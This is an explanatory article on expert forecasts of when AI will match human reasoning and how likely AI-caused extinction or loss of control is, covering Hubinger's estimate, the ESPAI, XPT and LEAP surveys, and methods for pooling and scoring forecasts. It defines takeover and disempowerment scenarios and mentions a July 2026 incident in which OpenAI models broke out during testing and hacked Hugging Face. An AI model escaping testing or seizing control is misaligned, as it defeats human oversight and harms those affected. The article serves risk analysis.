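# Expert estimates of when AI will surpass human reasoning and how likely it is to escape human control

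## What do these probabilities claim?

Researchers ask artificial intelligence (AI) scientists, forecasters and other specialists to estimate the year by which AI will match or exceed human reasoning, and the probability that humans will lose control of AI, with outcomes that range up to extinction. Both estimates express the respondents' beliefs about events that have never happened.

On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, published a probability of extinction that news outlets in several countries repeated. (Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend.) He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."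 He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. In a second post, which TheWrap quoted in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

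### What an estimate has to specify

Nobody can compare Hubinger's figure with another without knowing which event it concerns, by when, on what assumptions, and whose belief it is.

The event is the death of every human being, caused by AI, but Hubinger's phrasing was ambiguous. He wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and gave the figure in the next sentence. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, combined the two into a more than 10% chance that AI "could" do so. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, a weaker claim than the chance that it does. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported the figure as the odds of extinction itself, which is the more natural reading. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, backed Coxon but gave no figure and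 described a broader event, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as Axios quoted him in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Hubinger's deadline is September 2036 and Coxon's is around 2030, while Marks wrote only of "the next few years". The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, gave two deadlines for the same 10%: "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year and about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years. Hubinger did not say how he spreads the risk over time, but he ties it to systems that do not exist yet, so he presumably puts less of it in the early years. In that case, the summary would exaggerate the risk even more.

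He attached no conditions, so his figure has to cover every way the decade might go, including governments imposing a halt. He presented the view that AI could kill everyone as shared ("we") and the number as his own ("I personally"). Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to extinction. Coxon and Marks spoke for AI developers in general but didn't say how many agree.

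### How people received it

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg attributes most of the difference to timing, since a majority of Americans already opposed new data centers by September 2026. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience doesn't show how large the risk is.

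Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many readers took it for a communications blunder or fear marketing. The Los Angeles Times added that some cynics suspect the biggest companies of inviting regulation that would hold back new competitors. Coxon had made the opposite charge, that executives publicly understate their fears. Axios reporters had talked with dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly worried. This is some evidence that the fear is sincere but little evidence that the number is right, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" in the same article.

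The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, takes the statements at face value but does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He does think that unsupervised agents with hacking tools can do great harm. Someone who shares his view could accept everything Hubinger fears about superintelligence and still give a much lower probability for the next ten years.

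### Degrees of belief

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given the evidence they have. Statisticians often explain the idea with bets. Someone who gives rain a 10% chance should think $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, but Hubinger's estimate can be compared to a random draw instead. It means he thinks AI is as likely to kill everyone by 2036 as a blind draw is to produce a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red.

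An airline regulator can divide an aircraft type's accidents by its flights to get a frequency that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Axios compared Hubinger's warning to a Boeing safety chief announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. The analogy explains the alarm, but aviation risk can be calculated from a long record of flights, and there is no record of societies that built superintelligence. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That may well be so, but such uncertainty is no reason to treat the 10% as smaller.

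Probabilities can also come from a model. A weather service might run a simulation 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, see rain in 15 of the runs, and publish a 30% chance. Some AI forecasts work similarly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, describes "compute-centric" models, which project AI progress from trends in processing power and investment. The results follow from the models' assumptions. Someone still has to judge how far to trust those assumptions, and that judgment is again a subjective probability.

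Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gives an estimate himself, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who does so is making "a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Some critics go further and consider such numbers meaningless.

### Calibration, and why extinction escapes it

The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare their past forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

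Suppose that a forecaster faces ten questions, and that seven of the events happen.

| Forecast | Score on each of the 7 that happened | Score on each of the 3 that did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every event | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% for every event | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the seven, 10% for the three | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

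A forecaster who answers 90% to every question is overconfident and scores no better than one who always answers 50%. One who always answers 70% is perfectly calibrated but scores far worse than the forecast in the last row, because the same answer every time doesn't separate the events that will happen from those that won't.

Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, joked that Hubinger's figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. A football forecaster gives odds for 32 teams every season and knows the results by January, so after some years anyone can check whether about one in ten of the teams given a 10% chance reached the playoffs.

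Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. If humanity is alive in September 2036, a forecaster who said 10% gets a squared error of 0.01, one who said 1% gets 0.0001, and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever anyone is alive to calculate it, even if it was a poor reading of the evidence. Survival would be only weak evidence for 1% over 10%, because those forecasts gave it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. Hubinger's ">10%" is even harder to score, since 11% and 90% both satisfy it. Researchers can score the same people on nearer events, but a good record there may not carry over to extinction.

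### Milestones of capability

The dates experts give depend heavily on which milestone they have in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that people discussing AI timelines often mean different things, and he distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive or economic work at least as well as people, but the threshold varies between surveys. Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance or better at most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, uses a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same surveys, AI Impacts also asks about full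 automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. This 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues explain FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment cannot properly explain the gap.

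Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these. Machines that were slightly better than human workers at everything would count as HLMI but not as superintelligent. Danger also doesn't depend on reaching a particular milestone. CBS News reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that AI need not exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous, only enough of them.

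### Kinds of catastrophe

The events on the risk side overlap, and people often use one name for another.

| Term | What has to happen | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that act against their interests | Whether anyone dies, and whether humans regain control |
| Takeover | AI systems seize decisive power, for instance over governments, against human wishes | How many people survive |
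| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive but irreversibly lose their say over the future | Whether they live well or badly |
| Extinction | Every human dies | Whether AI acted alone or at someone's command |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Which of the two |
| Mass-death catastrophe | AI causes or helps cause a very large number of deaths, above a threshold that each survey sets | Whether humans stay in control |

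An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. If AI systems ran the companies, the courts and the armies, people might live in comfort but never again be able to change any decision that matters. This permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. AI can also contribute to mass death without escaping human control. For example, a terrorist group could have an AI design a virus and then release it, killing 50 million people. Humanity would survive, and the AI would have done what its users told it to do, while they could have switched it off at any moment.

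Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts gave roughly a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years. Although this is about twice Hubinger's 10%, it doesn't show that the experts are more pessimistic than he is. A disaster that killed eight million people would leave 99.9% of humanity alive, so they could consistently give this estimate and think extinction very unlikely.

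Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguished losing control of AI from the deaths that could follow. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. If that happens, "then most people could die", Axios quoted him as writing. He describes those deaths as possible rather than expected, and doesn't say that everyone could die.

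The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, but people often use it without defining the disaster or giving a deadline. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person who gives extinction from AI a 10% probability must give existential catastrophe from AI at least 10% over the same period. A person's estimate for mass death doesn't limit their estimate for disempowerment in this way, because either can occur without the other.

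In everyday use, "loss of control" also covers smaller incidents. The Los Angeles Times applies it to incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People recovered from those limited failures, so estimates for a lasting, large-scale loss of control don't cover them.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

A conditional probability assumes that some other event happens, while an unconditional one covers every way the future might go. Christiano's best-known figure is conditional. According to the summary that accompanies his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the world will do better than that, so 50% is not his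 unconditional forecast.

To get from conditional figures to an unconditional one, a forecaster weights each path by its own probability:

P(takeover) = P(takeover | race) × P(race) + P(takeover | no race) × P(no race)

The vertical bar stands for "given". Two people might both put the probability of takeover at 50% if companies race and 10% if they do not. If one thinks a race is 60% likely, their overall estimate is 0.30 + 0.04, or 34%. If the other thinks it is 20% likely, theirs is 0.10 + 0.08, or 18%. They agree about how dangerous AI is, so their estimates differ only because they disagree about how companies and governments will behave.

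The same arithmetic links Hubinger's figure to the forecasts of dates. If nearly all the risk he sees comes from superintelligence, his 10% is the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone by that date. To reach 10%, someone who thinks arrival is 50% likely must put the second chance at 20%, while someone who thinks arrival is 90% likely must put it at about 11%.

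Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as a reason to stop quoting single figures. When CNN asked him that month for the chance that AI kills all humans, he said a flat 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", as NDTV reported in *Can AI Kill Humans?*. He preferred to say that the risk is very low on the right path and could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. His answer cannot be compared with Hubinger's without a probability for each path.

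### Median and mean

Researchers can summarize a group's answers with the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted, or the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of people. Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 80% to 20%, the mean drops to 7.6% and the median stays at 5%. Answers about AI risk often include many low numbers and a few very high ones, so a headline that gives an "average" without identifying it as the median or the mean can mislead by a factor of several.

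For dates, "median" has a second meaning. A person's median year is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The survey's 2047 for HLMI is the median year of the respondents' combined forecast, which gives machines a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by then and a 50% chance of reaching it later or never. A mean year often can't be computed, because a forecast that gives even a small probability to "never" has no finite average date.

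## How are the estimates collected and combined?

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by asking each researcher for three points, each pairing a year with a probability, then fitting a curve to each person's points and averaging the curves. Other projects question fewer people for longer and combine the answers differently, so two published estimates can differ because of the method alone.

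### ESPAI, a mass survey

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They emailed everyone whose address they could find. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because a more specific topic might have drawn in people with strong opinions. Participants received $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people answered at least part of it.

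To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person a random selection of the questions. Some people forecast HLMI (1,714 answers) and others forecast FAOL (774 answers). Each respondent also estimated when AI would manage four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments, which produced about 250 estimates per task. Participants saw one of three wordings of the extinction question. One wording added the deadline "within the next 100 years", according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

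The researchers also randomly assigned each respondent one of two framings for all the questions about dates. Half got the fixed-probabilities framing and said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got the fixed-years framing and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last interval was 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier survey that the researchers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.) The fixed-years group gives later dates, and because the assignment was random, this systematic difference has to come from the framing.

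### XPT, a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June through October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were a mix of specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, general experts on existential risk, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in the three fields and 15 general experts among those who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

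The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, which recorded what each of them thought before hearing from anyone else. Later they worked in teams, where they read each other's written reasons, argued in comment threads and could revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organizers experimented with bonuses for people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. The organizers also added dozens of shorter-run questions so that they can compare the same people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

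XPT participants spent far more time on their answers than ESPAI respondents did, but the format had problems. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted to set up calls because they had never had a productive exchange of this kind in a comment thread. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, and it is hard to tell how much of that was due to real disagreement and how much to the slow, written format.

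### LEAP, a standing panel

In June 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

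Each wave has five or six questions. Every forecasting question comes with background information, recent figures where they exist, and rules for deciding the answer later. For quantities, participants usually enter three values. For example, someone who enters 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030 thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%, a 50% chance that it will be below 18% and a 75% chance that it will be below 28%. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

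The institute plans to repeat some questions to the LEAP panel from the second year on. ESPAI recruits a new sample each time, so a change in its forecast dates may reflect different respondents or changed opinions. LEAP can track changes in each person's answers, although people dropping out could still distort the trend.

### From three answers to a curve

A respondent who gives three points has said nothing about the years in between. To fill the gaps, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves for waiting times that start at zero, have no upper limit and often have a long tail. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

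F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx ÷ (Γ(k) θ^k)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%.

Suppose respondent A gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. These are the median answers in the fixed-probabilities half of the survey, as tabulated by Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

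(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

The best values are about 1.59 for *k* and about 15.5 years for *θ*. The resulting curve gives roughly 9.5%, 50.5% and 89.5% at the three points, each about half a percentage point from A's answer. It also gives probabilities that A never stated, such as 24% within 10 years.

Respondent B, in the fixed-years half, gives that half's median answers: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The best gamma curve for B gives about 13%, 27% and 51%, which is a noticeably worse fit. The researchers combine the two respondents by averaging the heights of their curves at each year.

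| Years after the survey | A's curve | B's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 13% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 27% | 39% |
| 40 | 82% | 51% | 67% |

The average curve reaches 50% after about 27 years, or around 2050 for a survey taken in October 2023. A's curve reaches 50% after 20 years and B's after 39. Grace and colleagues combined all the answers about HLMI in the same way, and their average curve crossed 50% in 2047.

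The researchers average probabilities rather than years, because extreme answers would distort an average of years. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and the researchers entered 100,000,000 years for them. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer for when FAOL becomes 50% likely was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. With averaged probabilities, a "never" answer adds almost nothing to the curve in the years of interest, and Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the exact number they had entered. They also removed logically impossible answers, such as a probability of having reached a milestone that falls over time.

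### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Grace and colleagues had to choose a family of curves, a measure of fit and a way to average. Adamczewski reran the 2023 data with other options to see which choices affect the estimates.

Adamczewski first examined the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's points but usually not all three. Most of the fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This can happen because the fit minimizes squared error, which counts the gap between 90% and 99.98% about the same as the gap between 50% and 60%, though the first is a far larger change of opinion. Adamczewski tried replacing squared error with log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also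 tried other families of curves, including the Weibull and the generalized gamma, and "flexible" curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points. None of this changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

The averaging rule mattered more. Adamczewski compared the mean of the curves with their median, which at each year is the middle respondent's probability. In the early years, a minority who expect AI very soon raise the mean above the median. In later decades, a minority of doubters keep it below. The median curve therefore starts lower and rises more steeply, which makes the group look more certain about the date. Adamczewski uses the median in his preferred version but has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement.

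His third change was to merge the answers about HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight for each, because he considers them two wordings of one question. He argues that readers will remember only one date whatever researchers do, and that publishing two lets readers choose which. He found seven papers that cited either result, and six of them gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one.

| Method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
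|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The merged median is 26 years later than the HLMI date and 37 years earlier than the FAOL date. His method gives about the same 50% dates as the original when applied to each question separately, so nearly all of that shift comes from merging. The merged date depends on the assumption that the two questions mean the same thing, but respondents clearly did not treat them that way.

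Adamczewski also warns against misreading the narrow band around the curve in the published charts. The band is narrow because the survey has enough respondents to measure the average opinion very precisely, but individual opinions vary much more. In his merged version, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. He recommends publishing that range and at least two dates instead of the median year alone.

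### Pooling single probabilities

The rule for combining answers can matter even more for a question such as the probability of extinction, where there is no curve to fit. If five respondents answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 13%.

The median is 5%, and the mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) ÷ 5 = 13.2%

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. Each probability *p* becomes odds, *o* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The next step is to multiply the *n* odds together and take the *n*th root:

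o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Here the fifth root is about 0.0358. Converting back with *p* = *o* ÷ (1 + *o*) gives about 3.5%.

For the same five answers, the mean is almost four times the geometric result. When one person changes their answer, the effect on the combined estimate also depends on the rule.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
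| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 5% | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| The highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The median is a good choice when some answers may be typing errors, jokes or deliberate exaggerations, because a few such answers barely change it. Murphy and colleagues note that simple medians have performed well in research on combining forecasts, and they use them for most LEAP results. But the median discards information. It would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 90% and 99%, even though two of the five people would then expect disaster. Medians for several possible outcomes also may not add up to 100%, so LEAP uses means when people divide their probability among scenarios.

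A simple argument supports using the mean. If one of the five people is right and nobody knows which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability is exactly 13.2%. But one respondent's estimate accounts for about three quarters of that figure. The difference between estimates of 0.1% and 0.001% is lost in the mean, though the first is a risk of one in 1,000 and the second is one in 100,000.

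The geometric mean of odds keeps that difference. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, while the odds implied by the ordinary mean in this example rise by a factor of only about 1.6. Its drawback is that a single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0% whatever the others think, provided nobody answers 100%. Adamczewski could not apply the rule to ESPAI for this reason, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. People usually deal with this by capping extreme answers, for instance by counting everything below 1% as 1%, but then the result depends heavily on the cap. He found that ESPAI's ordinary mean roughly matches a geometric mean with caps at 10% and 90%, and he considers those caps far too severe for a survey that asked about those very probabilities.

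The best way to combine the estimates depends on why some people gave very low answers. If people who say 0.1% have good reasons for being that sure, the geometric mean makes use of their knowledge. If they picked a small number to mean "very unlikely", it gives the exact number too much weight. People rarely have practice estimating probabilities this small, so I would be wary of a pooled estimate that depends on the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%.

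Murphy and colleagues also combine whole forecasts of quantities. They fit a curve to each participant's three values and mix the curves into one distribution, much as ESPAI does. They then split its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

For the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Forecasters' uncertainty about their own estimates accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between forecasters accounts for 47%. The split is about even across all such questions. Murphy and colleagues caution that mixing forecasts this way may not be the most accurate way to combine them, because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is itself poorly calibrated.

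### Paying for honest answers

ESPAI respondents got the same $50 whatever they answered. LEAP experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. It calculates them with proper scoring rules, under which people can expect their best score if they report what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. For someone who believes an event is 10% likely, the expected penalty for answering 10% is

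0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

The same person's expected penalty is 0.10 if they answer 0% and 0.13 if they answer 30%. Murphy and colleagues point out that a large prize for the top performers can undermine the incentive to answer honestly. It can tempt people to give extreme forecasts, since a bold guess that happens to be right is more likely to win.

Such prizes cannot reward a forecast of extinction by 2100, but XPT and LEAP let researchers check whether forecasters who are accurate on nearer-term questions make different long-term forecasts from the others. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose adding "intersubjective" measures, which test how well people predict other forecasters' judgments.

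The organizers concentrate on reciprocal scoring. They put the same question to separate groups of forecasters, ask each group to predict the others' answers, and reward the closest predictions. This lets them score forecasts without waiting for the event. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the groups expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on without talking to each other.

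Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that the method can motivate careful work, but weaker evidence that it does so on questions about extinction, because forecasters on ordinary questions can draw on similar past events and expect others to do the same.

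Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for hiding what they know. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 20% likely but expects the other group to say 4% will get the best score by answering 4%, even if she is right and they are wrong. Forecasters could also settle on a well-known published figure, whether or not it is sound, because they expect everyone else to give it.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This could be because better judges see less danger, or because people often assume others think as they do, which would have given an advantage to participants whose own views were close to the group's.

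LEAP also includes a metaprediction question, in which participants predict other panelists' answers. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predict what percentage of the panel will choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. No statistic can determine which scenario occurred because the scenarios are too broad, but the institute can score the predictions against the panel's votes.

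The answers are easy to misreport. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and Murphy and colleagues first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected the wording, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 70% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her prediction should be

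0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%

although she gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. The two numbers would be sure to match only if she expected the whole panel to recognize rapid progress when it happened and nobody to see it when it didn't.

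## When do experts expect AI to surpass human reasoning?

The LEAP panel last gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

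The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. A system that outperformed nearly all accountants and programmers but only the average judge would not qualify. A footnote describes the milestone as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

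This question, like LEAP's question about scenarios, depends on a panel vote. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical. Panelists who expect their colleagues to recognize AGI only some years after it arrives should give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

In the same wave, panelists forecast a much narrower milestone, based on the "time horizon" that the research nonprofit METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Experts and superforecasters therefore expect about 20 years between AI that reliably does a day's programming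 and AI that meets the panel's definition of AGI. Many of the much earlier forecasts from other groups are based on the assumption that automated programming and research will shorten that interval.

### What the 2050 date leaves out

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that it doesn't. To include that possibility, multiply the two probabilities:

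P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t* | AGI before 2100)

| Date | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. The same calculation moves the 25% date from 2039 to about 2042.

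The correction is larger for people who doubt that AGI will arrive at all. Someone who gave a 60% chance of AGI before 2100 would reach even odds only when the conditional probability reached 83%, which happens well after 2065 on the panel's curve. Someone who gave less than 50% would not reach even odds this century.

The 2057 figure is approximate, partly because nobody knows the shape of the curve between 2050 and 2065. The larger problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the panelist in the middle of one set may not be in the middle of the other. Suppose the panel had three members:

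| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AGI by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three people's overall probabilities is 25%. If A's conditional answer were 90%, B's 20% and C's 50%, both medians would stay the same, but the overall median would be 45%. The error disappears if the people who are surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That pattern seems likely, so 2057 is probably a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

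Later waves of LEAP have not replaced these dates. Wave 9 covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on Wave 10, which ended on July 7, 2026 and dealt mainly with health, economic growth and life satisfaction.

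### Two more surveys of researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth round of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The researchers answered in December 2024, earlier than LEAP's respondents. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2098. Differences in wording and definition may explain part of the 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

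According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and about 10%, or 2,052 people, responded. It then removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at these venues.

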